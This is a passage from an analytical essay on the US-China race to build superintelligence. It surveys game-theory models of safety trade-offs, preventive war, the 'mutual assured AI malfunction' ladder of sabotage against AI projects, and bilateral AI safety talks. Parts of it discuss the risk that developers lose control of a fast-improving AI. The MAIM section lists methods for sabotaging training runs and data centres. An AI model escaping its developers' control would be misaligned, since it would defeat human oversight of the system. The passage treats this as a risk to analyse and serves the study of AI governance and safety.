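With full enmity, a leader 0.3 ahead takes a 70% risk of disaster, while a leader 1 ahead takes none. Learning that a bitter rival is close therefore raises the risk. With less enmity, however, two teams are safer knowing about each other than knowing only about themselves, as the fourth row of the table shows.

The model assumes that the rivals exist. A team with no rivals has no reason to skimp on safety, but if it wrongly believes it has one equal rival, and µ and *e* are both 1, it takes a 50% risk of disaster. Extending the calculation to a team that is unsure whether it has a rival, with any rival equally unsure, gives total safety until the chance of a rival exceeds two in three. That is reassuring, but the model excludes teams that would prefer a disaster to a rival's victory, as some governments might.

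### Luck, and laggards that won't give up

In Armstrong's model the highest score always wins, which is a strong assumption about research. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, added luck. A state whose performance (capability minus safety) is *k* beats a rival with performance *k′* with probability

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−m(k − k′)))

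In the model, *m* is the decisiveness of the race. If *m* is 0, the race is a coin toss, and as *m* grows, the model approaches Armstrong's. If *m* is 6, a state in an even race can raise its chance of winning from 50% to about 65% by cutting its safety from 1 to 0.9.

With µ at 1.44 and enmity at 0.9, a decisiveness of 6 is also the point where the effect of information changes direction. Compared with each state knowing only its own capabilities, knowing each other's makes disaster more likely above 6 and less likely below it. When decisiveness is low, a small lead does little to determine the outcome, so even a state that knows its rival is close has little reason to take risks, while a leader that learns its rival is far behind still becomes more cautious.

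So whether openness is safer depends on the third premise of the American argument, that arriving first is decisive. Anyone who thinks a lead of a few months would be decisive has some reason to fear openness between close rivals. But the evidence so far supports only a temporary advantage in cyber operations. If that is all a short lead brings, Washington and Beijing would be safer knowing more about each other's programmes.

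Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the model with historical examples. They blame the missile race of the late 1950s on private information, because the United States wrongly thought it was behind, and they suggest that a credible Soviet disclosure might have prevented it. South Africa, by contrast, built nuclear weapons in secret and did not set off a race. But they chose these examples to fit the model, and building more missiles is different from skipping safety checks.

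The atomic bomb is a closer match. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists were still publishing important results. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed, and the United States was spending heavily on the project. The physicist Edward Teller feared that a bomb might ignite the atmosphere. His colleagues calculated that this was very unlikely, and the Americans tested a bomb in July 1945, two months after Germany surrendered, although some of the scientists were still worried.

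The basic model also assumes that only the winner can cause a disaster. When Emery-Xu and colleagues allowed the loser's carelessness to cause one too, both sides took fewer precautions. Each side's own care protects it less, because the other side can still cause a disaster. This version is probably more realistic for AI, since a company can do harm with a dangerous AI system even if a rival has a better one.

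In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) modelled a race in which states learn more about a technology over time, and can use it now or wait until they know how to use it safely. A laggard that is far behind, or only moderately hostile, holds back unless it catches up. A very hostile laggard that is fairly close will gamble on using the technology before it knows how to do so safely. The most dangerous race may therefore be one with a capable rival slightly behind, and a China that trails by four to nine months could be in that position if enmity is high. They also found that safety improvements can be partly offset, because a state may respond to a safer technology by using a riskier version of it.

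### How likely must a secret racer be?

A simpler example is more useful for policy, because governments don't choose a safety level from a continuous scale. Suppose the United States must either hold back or race, without knowing whether China is racing in secret. The illustrative numbers show how much the United States values each outcome.

| | China holds back | China races in secret |
|---|---|---|
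| United States holds back | 4 | 0 |
| United States races | 3 | 1 |

Let *q* be the chance that China is racing. Holding back is worth 4(1 − *q*) on average, and racing is worth 3(1 − *q*) + *q*. Holding back is better as long as *q* is below 50%.

Now suppose that losing to a secret racer would be a catastrophe, worth −10 instead of 0. Holding back is then worth 4(1 − *q*) − 10*q*, and it is better only while *q* is below one in twelve, or about 8%. In general, the threshold is

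q* = G / (G + L)

where *G* is what the United States gains by holding back when China does too, and *L* is what it loses by holding back when China races. In the first case both are 1. In the second, *L* is 11.

The earlier example about searching for a secret programme started from a 20% chance that one existed. Finding nothing lowered this to 5% if the search was good and 15% if it was poor. If losing is worth 0, the United States should hold back in both cases, so the quality of its intelligence makes no difference. If losing is worth −10, it should hold back at 5% and race at 15%. Better intelligence would then be very valuable because it could change the decision.

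The answer is very sensitive to the other numbers too:

| Assumption | Hold back while the chance of a secret racer is below |
|---|---|
| Losing to a secret racer is worth 0 | 50% |
| Losing is worth −10 | 8% |
| Losing is worth −10, but a secret racer would succeed only half the time | 20% |
| Losing is worth −10, and a race between the two is worth −8 instead of 1 | 33% |
| Losing is worth −10, and racing while China holds back is worth 5 instead of 3 | Never |

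The third row matters because small secret programmes are the easiest to hide. The 15% left after a poor search includes small laboratories that could not beat a cautious United States. A failed secret programme counts here as no worse than mutual restraint, which is a little optimistic.

The fourth row covers people who think a race would probably end in war or in an AI that nobody can control. If racing is almost as bad as losing, there is little to gain by joining in.

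The last row is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country does better by racing whatever its rival does, although both would be better off if neither raced. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models the contest this way. In its model, a country's security equals its own capability minus a multiple of its rival's, so any country that pauses for safety becomes less secure, and both cut safety to the minimum. But the formula has no term for a disaster that hits both countries. This omission makes racing look compulsory, and the two sides of the debate disagree mainly about whether it is justified. An essay on the forum LessWrong, *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, disputes the comparison.

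*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models states that either pause, which is safe, or race, which carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. (This is separate from the 15% chance of a secret programme.) The outcome depends on how bad the states think the catastrophe would be. If they think it would be bad enough, both pause. If they fear it less than losing and the race is close, both race. In between, each would pause if it trusted the other to do the same.

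In the fourth outcome, which American advocates of racing fear, the leader pauses and the laggard races. This happens when the leader is frightened of a catastrophe and likely to win anyway, while the laggard is less frightened and sees a chance to overtake. Roussel and colleagues found that pausing makes sense in more cases when winning brings a smaller advantage, or when states are moderately unsure whether anyone can build superintelligence at all. Their 15% figure is a judgement based on surveys in which 38% to 51% of AI researchers saw at least a 10% chance of a disaster on this scale. Two of the team work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligence until it is safe. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), a study for RAND, also found that adding risks such as misuse and misalignment to a race model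 could create conditions for cooperation.

All these calculations treat *q* as something to guess at, but an announced American crash programme would itself raise it.

### Does racing defeat itself?

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that anyone who accepts the usual reasons for racing should conclude that racing is a mistake. They grant that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments are rational and know this. They then describe three barriers the United States would have to overcome to win.

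China would have good reason to stop an American project by force or to steal its results. If Chinese spies can get in, the American project speeds up China's own.

Next, the United States would have to keep control of what it had built. A system that could defeat every army in the world could also defeat the American one. It would have to improve extremely fast, or other countries would have time to catch up. The faster it improves, the less time researchers have to check that their methods of control still work. The power and speed that would make winning so valuable would therefore also make losing control more likely and more damaging.

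Finally, whoever controlled the system would hold the same advantage over everyone else in the United States, including Congress and the courts. A project built quickly and in secret would give the public little chance to limit that power.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a trust dilemma, in which each side wants to hold back if it expects the other to. They value mutual restraint at 10, racing against a restrained rival at 2, a mutual race at 1, and restraint against a racer at 0. With these values, the threshold formula gives 8/9, so the United States should hold back unless it is at least 89% sure that China is racing. They therefore think an agreement could work even if inspections were far from perfect.

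That threshold is surprisingly relaxed for people who assume that losing means being at a rival's mercy. It follows from scoring a lost race only one point worse than a mutual race. They can defend this scoring if a mutual race would lead to war, dictatorship or an uncontrollable AI. An advocate who thinks the United States would probably win and stay free will reject the numbers and therefore the conclusion.

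In another of their examples, which is less favourable to restraint, the United States thinks that building superintelligence carries a 10% risk of losing control, but that there is a 20% chance China will build it if the United States does not. If both outcomes are equally terrible, a government that cares only about the country's survival will build. It would hold back if the chance of a Chinese programme were 5%, and go ahead if it were 15%. The dividing line of 10% is close to the 8% above, although the reasoning is quite different.

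The argument is strongest against people who expect a sudden, decisive breakthrough. Most of it does not apply to someone who expects AI to strengthen countries gradually, since no single system would then overwhelm everyone. But that person also has much less reason to want a Manhattan Project.

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung made a similar case in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (October 2026), but the first danger they name is that the United States might lose. They see little sign that China is racing to superintelligence, so an American sprint could start a contest that the United States did not need to enter and might not win. The other two dangers are war and loss of control.

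Rendall and colleagues argue that a race would leave less time to solve alignment (getting an AI to pursue the goals its designers intend), draw people and money away from that work, and hide it from outside critics. The least cautious developer could also decide the outcome for everybody. They cite a 2020 survey that found 72 research projects on AGI in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. Few of those projects could afford a frontier model today, but the concern applies to any that can. They give good reasons to expect a race to slow alignment work, but they don't measure by how much.

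### Can a lead buy safety?

The best reply to these arguments is that a lopsided race is much less dangerous than a close one. This is why Aschenbrenner wanted the United States to have a healthy lead, which he wrote would give it "room to maneuver", including time for extra work on alignment.

The models mostly support him. In Armstrong's formula, the leader's safety rises in proportion to its lead until safety reaches its maximum. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that states compete less when they learn they are far apart. So a race does not have to end in a scramble, at least if the leader is well ahead and knows it.

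Rendall and colleagues answer that Aschenbrenner assumes too much about both governments. China would have to let the United States reach superintelligence and then accept its terms. The United States would have to want to use its lead for safety, and Rendall and colleagues see little sign that the Trump administration does. Amodei's proposed slowdown was something like a test of that second assumption, since it would have used the American lead for safety. Trump refused it, though a different president might have agreed.

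Belief in a hidden rival makes it even harder to use a lead for safety, because the leader has to know it is ahead. In Armstrong's model with full enmity, a leader that is 1 ahead but thinks it is only 0.3 ahead will take a 70% risk of disaster when it could have taken none. A president who is told that Chinese companies are eight months behind, but suspects that a secret laboratory has caught up, will not feel free to pause for six months. The advocates who rely most on the argument from secrecy are therefore the least able to promise that a lead will improve safety.

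It also matters how the United States gets its lead. Export controls and better security at the laboratories hold rivals back without making dangerous systems arrive sooner, while a crash programme speeds up their arrival. Suppose a crash programme added three months to the American lead but brought superintelligence forward by a year. Alignment researchers would gain three months at the end but lose twelve before that. The final months may be more valuable because researchers would have the actual systems to study, but they would have to be about four times as valuable to make up for the loss. The case for a lead therefore supports guarding chips and secrets much more strongly than it supports a Manhattan Project. If Stafford, Trager and Dafoe are right, even holding a rival back carries a risk, because a hostile rival that is behind but still close enough to win may respond by cutting corners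 on safety.

### Has competition shortened safety testing?

Fear of an unseen rival probably weakens safety work, though the clearest case comes from rivalry between well-known companies. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given staff and outside testers only days to check its latest models for dangerous abilities, down from months. People familiar with the testing blamed competitive pressure. OpenAI said it had made its tests more efficient, partly by automating them, so the shorter time may not have made them less careful.

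That same month OpenAI revised its safety framework to say that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to confirm first that the risks had really changed, and to announce any adjustment publicly. Even with those conditions, the policy is close to the behaviour that Armstrong and colleagues modelled, in which one team's precautions depend on how careful its rivals are. OpenAI's closest competitors at the time were other American companies, whose releases it could see.

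Fear of China has had a more visible effect on government rules. Trump cited the American lead when he called off the signing of his testing order in May 2026, and the version he signed in June is voluntary. It is hard to measure how much testing was lost, because nobody can say how long companies would have tested under a stricter order. Trump was also concerned with China's publicly known AI work rather than a secret programme.

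## Could belief in a secret programme lead to sabotage or war?

A government that fears a rival's secret programme can race against it or try to stop it. If it tries to stop it, covert sabotage is more likely than open war, because sabotage takes few resources and a government may think thin evidence is enough to justify it. An open attack on China's data centres would be extremely dangerous because China is a nuclear power. It could make sense only to leaders who believed that AGI would soon give China a decisive advantage and who thought they knew which sites to hit. Such leaders could start a war even if they were wrong on both points.

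### Why states attack before they have to

The political scientist James Fearon gave a standard explanation of preventive war in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). War is wasteful, so two states can usually find a settlement that both prefer to fighting. The settlement may fail if one of them is about to become much stronger. The rising state can promise not to demand more later, but nobody can make it keep that promise, so the other state may prefer to fight while its chances are still good. Fearon called this a commitment problem.

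Count everything in dispute as worth 1. The declining state would win a war today with probability p₁, and a later war with the lower probability p₂. War costs the declining state c_A and the rising state c_B. Attacking now is worth p₁ − c_A to the declining state. Later, the rising state will concede at most p₂ + c_B, because it would rather fight than give up more. If the declining state cares mainly about the long run, it does better to attack now when

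p₁ − p₂ > c_A + c_B

A fall in one side's chances from 70% to 40% would justify war if the two sides' combined losses from fighting were less than 30% of the value of what they were disputing. The fall can never exceed 100 percentage points, so a full nuclear war, which would destroy more than either side could win, never meets this condition.

Debs and Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, added uncertainty about hidden arming. They point out that most large and rapid shifts in power come from a decision to arm, which a rival can try to deter by threatening to attack. If everyone could see the decision, the threat would work and peace would hold. But a state that can arm in secret may be tempted to finish before its rivals can respond. Its rivals know this, and may attack without conclusive evidence that it is arming. A state is tempted to strike when it cannot tell whether a rival has a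 secret programme, and such a programme would harm it more than the strike would.

As a simplified example, suppose a strike always works and does the attacker a tenth of the harm that a successful hidden programme would. The attacker then gains from striking whenever it thinks the chance of a programme is above 10%. A rival that understood this would arm in secret about 10% of the time, since arming more often would guarantee an attack. If the attacker has no other information, nine out of ten of its strikes will hit a country with no programme. Debs and Monteiro similarly conclude that more effective preventive wars are more likely to target states that are not arming, and they apply their theory to the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

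Uncertainty about how power will shift, however, makes war less likely. *Peaceful Uncertainty* drops the usual assumption that states know the coming shift, and instead has them estimate it from past and present capabilities. Commitment problems still cause wars in this model, but less often than in standard models. So doubt about how much AGI would change the balance of power lowers the risk of an attack, even though doubt about whether China has a secret programme raises it.

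### Does AI meet the conditions?

AGI could fit the theory rather well, since a state would have to choose to build it and could hide at least part of the work. It is much less certain that AGI would shift power quickly enough. *AI and International Security*, a 2026 OpenAI paper by Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, argues that a country that is permanently behind loses more by attacking the leader's AI than by waiting if more computing brings gradual gains. If more computing instead brings an abrupt and decisive jump, an early attack may look less bad than waiting. China is behind in the present race, so this reasoning gives Beijing a motive to attack American AI, just as Washington may have a motive to attack Chinese AI.

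Riskier actions also need stronger evidence. Suppose, for illustration, that a rival's successful secret programme would do a country 100 units of harm, and that a war would be just as bad. If a missile strike on a data centre has a one-in-ten chance of starting a war, its expected harm is 10 units. If covert sabotage has a one-in-a-hundred chance, its expected harm is 1 unit. Either action is worthwhile if the probability that the programme exists exceeds the action's expected harm divided by the harm it would be expected to prevent if the programme does exist.

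| Action | Chance that it stops the programme | Average cost | Worthwhile if the chance of a programme is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile strike on a known site | 50% | 10 | 20% |
| Missile strike on a guessed site | 10% | 10 | 100%, so never |
| Covert sabotage | 30% | 1 | About 3% |

In the earlier example, the probability of a secret programme was 15% after a poor search and 5% after a good one. Both would justify sabotage here, but neither would justify missiles. The true numbers could be very different, and the figure for sabotage leaves out any retaliation, but the ordering is likely to hold. The middle row is a particular problem for anyone who wants to bomb a secret programme, because secrecy makes it hard to hit. An attacker in a hurry might settle for the data centres it can find, most of which belong to ordinary companies.

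The risk of war depends as much on what leaders believe about AI as on what it can do. *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND study by Burdette and Demelash, examines which variables push states towards preventive war. Import AI's short answer to whether the race makes war more likely was "Yes, if people believe in powerful AI". Warning officials that AGI will transform the balance of power may get them to take its dangers seriously, but it also gives them a reason to attack whoever seems about to build it.

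### Mutual assured AI malfunction

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) sets out the best-known proposal for keeping the peace, which relies on the threat of sabotage. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, wrote it with the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then of Scale AI. Two months before the paper appeared, Wang had taken out his advertisement telling President Trump that America must win the AI war.

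Hendrycks and colleagues reject a Manhattan Project for superintelligence. They picture the government using the Defense Production Act to gather AI chips and top researchers, many of whom are Chinese nationals, in a compound in the American desert. The compound would be easy to see by satellite and vulnerable to attack. They argue that the plan assumes China would wait quietly for the United States either to dominate it or to lose control of the technology. They expect "extreme escalation" to be the typical outcome. Even a project that stayed under control and produced no superweapon would look to Beijing like a bid for a monopoly on power.

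They think a more stable arrangement already exists, and call it mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. The name refers to mutual assured destruction, the Cold War standoff in which neither superpower could launch a nuclear attack without being destroyed in return. Under MAIM, any state that makes an aggressive bid for sole control of superintelligence must expect its rivals to disable the project before it succeeds. The rivals have two reasons to act: they would be at the winner's mercy if the project worked, and in danger from the AI itself if its makers lost control. Hendrycks and colleagues lay out the possible attacks as a ladder:

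| Step | Examples |
|---|---|
| Espionage | Reading developers' messages, breaking into their devices |
| Covert sabotage | Quietly spoiling a training run, making chips fail more often, stealing the model |
| Open cyberattack | Deleting code, disabling a data centre's cooling or power |
| Physical attack | Striking data centres or the power plants that supply them |
| Wider hostilities | Attacking many data centres, threatening targets unrelated to AI |

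They say they are not advocating attacks, any more than people who analysed mutual assured destruction were advocating nuclear war. That is partly fair, and they think physical attacks are probably unnecessary. But they also advise states to build up their arsenals of cyberattacks against AI projects, which means they are recommending that states prepare for sabotage as well as describing it.

The comparison with nuclear deterrence also has a weak point. A government retaliates for a nuclear attack after missiles have been launched, and a launch is hard to mistake for anything else. Under MAIM, a government has to act before a rival finishes its AI project, based on a judgement about what that project might produce.

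### Would the threat of sabotage keep the peace?

A threat deters only if the other side knows what would trigger it. Hendrycks and colleagues write that a state can expect an attack if any rival believes its project poses "an unacceptable risk", so the most nervous government sets the threshold. Elsewhere they consider AGI too vague a threshold and instead single out expert virology, highly sophisticated hacking and fully automated AI research. The last is their main worry. If an AI did research 100 times faster than a person, ten thousand copies of it could design the next generation of AI by themselves, and their makers could lose control of the process. But companies in both countries already automate part of this work, and nobody may notice when it goes from mostly to fully automated.

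Even a clear line is of little use if nobody can tell who has crossed it. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI adviser, doubts that outward signs alone can show whether a data centre's computing serves civilian or military purposes. He was writing in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a RAND collection. Hendrycks and colleagues answer that espionage is easy, since a single unknown flaw in Slack or the iPhone would be enough to spy on most companies. They add that the threat of sabotage gives states leverage to demand inspections, which would spare data centres that only run chatbots for the public. They may well be right about companies, but a military laboratory trying to hide would presumably avoid such products.

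Building data centres underground to escape attack would take three to five times as long, could cost several hundred billion dollars, and would still leave them vulnerable to hackers and disloyal staff. Spreading the computers across smaller sites would be harder to counter. Parshall estimates that ten sites too small for satellites to spot reliably could complete a training run twice the size of Grok 4's in two years. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that AI inspectors could examine code on site and report only whether it broke the rules. This might help once developers no longer need giant data centres, but inspectors, whether human or AI, would still need to know which sites to visit.

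Timing may be the most serious difficulty. Hendrycks and colleagues suppose that automated research might speed up progress tenfold. If it did, and a rival took three months to discover the programme, the leader would by then have made two and a half years' worth of ordinary progress. Destroying a data centre at that point might achieve little, because a finished model can be copied elsewhere. The threat of attacks on other valuable targets could still deter a state from starting, but only if it expected to be caught. The obvious remedy for rivals is to sabotage early, which means acting on weaker evidence.

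Suspicion of secret programmes weakens deterrence, because deterrence also requires that a state which holds back will be left alone. If a country that builds superintelligence has an 80% chance of being attacked and one that holds back has a 10% chance, holding back makes a country much safer. If rivals are so suspicious that the figures are 60% and 50%, holding back makes it only slightly safer, and the country has little reason not to build.

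Covert attacks are also hard to distinguish from accidents. Training runs often go wrong by themselves, which Hendrycks and colleagues see as useful cover for a saboteur. But a victim who mistakes sabotage for a software bug won't learn that continuing is dangerous. Governments may also blame each other for genuine bugs. In the RAND collection, Karl Mueller notes that threats of retaliation work poorly when a state can't tell who attacked it. A working incident channel between Washington and Beijing could at least let each government ask the other about a suspected attack.

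Hendrycks and colleagues are probably right that governments will spy on and sabotage each other's AI projects, with or without a theory to justify it, but it is much less clear that this leads to stability. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes relying on mutual restraint, assurance and resilience instead of threats of preventive war. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) likewise calls for the United States to make its AI industry harder to cripple and to prepare defences against AI-assisted attacks, whoever reaches AGI first. Neither proposal would stop a determined secret programme, but a country that expects to survive a rival's breakthrough has less reason to strike on a rumour of one.

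### The proposal to study strikes on Chinese data centres

On 27 August 2026 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, published *Superpowers and AGI* by Jacob Stokes, who worked on national security in the Obama administration. One of its recommendations is a simulation in which officials would work out when and how to act against a Chinese AGI effort. Stokes discusses options ranging from diplomacy and espionage to cyberattacks and military strikes on data centres, including strikes before China has AGI.

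At an online event on 3 September, Stokes said the Pentagon, the National Security Agency and others should start working out what intelligence they would need to justify such actions. The South China Morning Post reported this the next day, and 华侨网, a Chinese-language news site, summarised its story. Headlines soon became blunter than the proposal, as in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes* (Wilkins, 2026), on the technology site Futurism. Stokes himself called strikes the most dangerous option and the one most likely to lead to war, according to *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager*, a report in the French technology press.

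There is a good case for governments deciding in advance what would count as proof of a secret programme, because they would then be less likely to accept a rumour in a crisis. They would also learn how demanding the standard has to be. Satellites can't show what a data centre is training, so the proof would have to come from spies or hackers.

Stokes's own findings suggest that the case for a strike is weak. He judges that AGI is not the "North Star" for China's AI community that it is for Silicon Valley, and that it may never be. He argues that AGI would not automatically bring geopolitical dominance, since the state that had it would still need to turn it into wealth and military power. If that takes years, the other side has time to respond without a strike. His main worry is a surprise Chinese breakthrough, perhaps in robotics, but if US officials had not seen the breakthrough coming,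 they would be unlikely to know which sites to target.

William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project On Government Oversight, warned that strikes could start a war between two nuclear powers. He called it "the height of recklessness" to attack data centres because of how China might use them in future.

On 1 March 2026, the day after the United States and Israel went to war with Iran, Iranian drones struck two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates, according to Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers*. An attack soon afterwards damaged a third in Bahrain. The Intercept (2026) called this the first deliberate attack on private data centres in military history. The Washington Times (2026) reported that Iran's Revolutionary Guards also threatened the Stargate AI data centre in the Emirates if American forces bombed Iran's electricity grid. These attacks showed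 that fairly simple drones can set a data centre on fire. They provide little evidence about whether a government would start a war to prevent AGI, because Iran was already fighting one.

A closer precedent is China's own nuclear programme. The Kennedy administration seriously considered crippling it in the early 1960s, and in 1963 sounded out Moscow about joint action. The Soviet Union was not interested, the United States did not attack, and China tested its first bomb in October 1964. American leaders held back from bombing a known weapons programme in a country that could not yet retaliate with nuclear weapons. China now can, so they would have far more to lose from an attack today.

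### AI and nuclear deterrence

The calculation changes if leaders think AI is about to make nuclear weapons useless. For that to happen, AI would have to let one country destroy all of another's nuclear weapons in a first strike, or stop nearly all of them from reaching their targets.

Fearon, who also contributed to the RAND collection, thinks neither is likely. A first strike would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden warheads almost simultaneously. Thousands of steps would have to go right, and nobody could rehearse the whole operation. If 1,000 independent steps each worked 99.9% of the time, the chance of all of them working would be about 37%. The defender can add decoys, disconnect its command systems from outside networks and move its launchers at random. It could also keep missile submarines in large lakes, out of reach of anti-submarine forces.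 A perfect missile shield would be even harder to achieve, and an enemy could respond to one by smuggling bombs into the country in advance.

Fearon concludes that reaching AGI first would not let a country conquer or coerce a nuclear-armed rival. He points out that North Korea has 7% of America's population and a tiny economy, but its nuclear weapons make an invasion far too dangerous. If he is right, the third premise of the American argument fails in the case that matters most, and so does the strongest reason for a preventive strike on China.

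Pruet and colleagues are less confident, mainly because AI could speed up research so much. They imagine AI making research on undersea sensors ten times faster from 2030. By 2040 the field would have made a century's worth of progress at the earlier pace, before the last of the US Navy's 12 planned Columbia-class submarines had gone on its first patrol. Submarines deter because they are hard to find, and a navy that had planned to use them for decades could not replace them in a few years. Better superconductors, for example, could help sensors detect the magnetic disturbance a steel hull causes. The tenfold figure is an assumption, though, and Pruet and colleagues knew of no confirmed AI breakthrough in superconductors.

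The disagreement is mostly about whether countermeasures would be ready in time. Fearon's list is convincing for a country with several years to prepare. China has far fewer warheads than the United States, so its leaders would have reason to worry sooner. They might respond by building more weapons, putting them on higher alert or giving local commanders more authority to fire, any of which would make an accidental war more likely. Fearon accepts that efforts to restore deterrence could be dangerous, and thinks the greatest risk would come in a crisis, when each side fears that the other is about to strike first.

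Fear of a secret programme can be enough to cause sabotage or war. Mueller argues that stability depends on what leaders believe about AI, even when they are wrong. Pruet and colleagues add that important discoveries could come from a small data centre that outsiders have almost no chance of noticing. A Chinese general can count American submarines from satellite photographs of their bases, but has no comparable way to check a rumour that an American laboratory has learned to find Chinese submarines. Sarah Kreps, another contributor to the collection, thinks a long period of such uncertainty would be more dangerous than AGI itself, and that a faster and more open race might therefore be safer. Her argument for openness is stronger than her argument for speed, since faster progress would also leave less time for countermeasures.

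### How an American crash programme would look from Beijing

An American project to build AGI first would put China in the position of Fearon's declining state. Washington could promise to use the technology kindly, but Beijing would have no way to enforce the promise. This would hold even if Chinese leaders did not believe in AGI themselves, as long as they saw that the American government did and was spending accordingly.

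An American Manhattan Project for AI could prompt China to start the rival programme it was meant to beat. Benjamin Todd, who co-founded the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, has described conversations in China that suggested this. Private conversations are weak evidence of what the leadership would do, but the idea is plausible. Beijing is still only studying whether to build ultra-large computing clusters, and an announcement from Washington would give anyone there who wanted them a strong argument.

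China might also adopt the "fast follower" strategy Mueller describes, in which it would leave the expensive pioneering to American laboratories, steal or copy the results, and rely on using them more effectively. Chinese companies already work somewhat like this. Attacking the American project would then be counterproductive, because it would destroy what China hoped to copy, while espionage would become even more valuable. This is the least violent of the likely responses, but it would mean that an American crash programme sped up China's progress.

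The strategy works only if Beijing expects to survive coming second. Otherwise, it could sabotage the project, or build more nuclear weapons to make sure that no American breakthrough could disarm it. The second response has a precedent. Fearon notes that American missile defences, and the US withdrawal from the treaty that limited them, seem to have encouraged Russia to develop Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that no missile shield could stop. Beijing would also have a new reason to disrupt the supply of chips from Taiwan, because American AI depends on them far more than Chinese AI does. That could lead to the war that both governments have tried for decades to avoid.

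The reaction to Stokes's report gives some idea of how Chinese media might present such a project. Kankan News, a Shanghai news service, said the report had exposed America's "black hand", and its headline quoted an AI expert who thought the talk of attack showed that the United States was getting anxious. 华侨网 was also hostile, but noted that a think tank's report is not a government decision. That caveat would not apply to an official programme to reach AGI before China.

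Hiding the American project might delay a Chinese response, but American AI companies and their researchers are well known, and their sudden silence would be hard to miss. Beijing would then have to guess how far the project had got and whether it threatened China's nuclear forces. Debs and Monteiro expect states in that position to attack without proof.

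## Has rivalry stopped the two countries from cooperating on AI safety?

Rivalry has not stopped the United States and China from talking about AI safety. Their officials have held at least two formal dialogues on AI, in May 2024 and September 2026, and after the second they agreed to set up a channel for warning each other about serious incidents. But neither government has promised the other that it will slow down, test a model before release or admit inspectors.

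### Geneva and Lima, 2024

President Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to hold government talks on AI when they met in California in November 2023. Officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The Americans sent technical specialists led by Tarun Chhabra, who now works for Anthropic, and Seth Center of the State Department. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) reports that China sent political and foreign policy officials and that the discussion drifted towards politics and trade. Afterwards the US said it had raised China's misuse of AI, and China said it had protested against American restrictions on its AI industry. The meeting produced no commitments, and there was no second round.

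The two governments also wanted different things from the talks, and their aims would have been awkward to combine even if relations had been friendly. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* compares Beijing's approach to its earlier climate talks with Washington, which were partly technical and partly a way to stabilise the whole relationship. The National Security Council and the State Department, which jointly led the American side, wanted a specialised channel for managing risk.

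In Lima in November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". MacCarthy and Schonander point out that this was not a formal agreement, and that neither country made its restraint depend on the other's. The two governments negotiated when and where to make the statement, but each had its own reasons for the policy. The United States gave up nothing, because it had already adopted the policy in its 2022 nuclear review. China's statement was a modest gain because it had not stated the policy publicly before, but nobody can check whether either country is keeping its word.

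Four months before the Lima meeting, China suspended talks on nuclear arms control in protest at American arms sales to Taiwan. Despite this dispute, the two countries issued a joint statement on AI.

### How the talks restarted

After the Geneva talks, officials held no dialogue on AI for 28 months. The change of president and the tariff war of 2025 probably explain more of this gap than fear of Chinese AGI does, though there isn't enough public evidence to be sure.

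MacCarthy and Schonander trace the revival to 7 April 2026, when Anthropic announced that its Mythos model had found previously unknown software flaws and that the company would not release the model publicly. Trump and Xi met in Beijing the following month. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, then said the two countries would "set up a protocol" to keep such models away from non-state actors, such as criminals and terrorists. On 19 May China's foreign ministry confirmed that the leaders had agreed to an intergovernmental dialogue.

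The dialogue's first meeting was on Sunday 20 September in New York, where Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng were holding trade negotiations. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) covered AI in a single sentence at the end. China's commerce ministry described the meeting as the first dialogue on AI under the two countries' trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Bessent said the United States had proposed that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents affecting national security, as reported in Roytburg's *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (2026) for Fortune.

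Xi visited the White House later that week, and both governments then published what they had agreed. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both texts. The White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" that would meet again "by November 2026", while China's State Council announced a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" that would meet again "in November 2026". In both versions, the countries would exchange views on risks and benefits and set up a channel for incidents. The White House also said the two sides had agreed to call AI "super intelligence", according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026), but the Chinese text doesn't use the term.

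The Chinese release included a related agreement by the two armed forces to sign a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible", according to Global Times' *China, US reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026).

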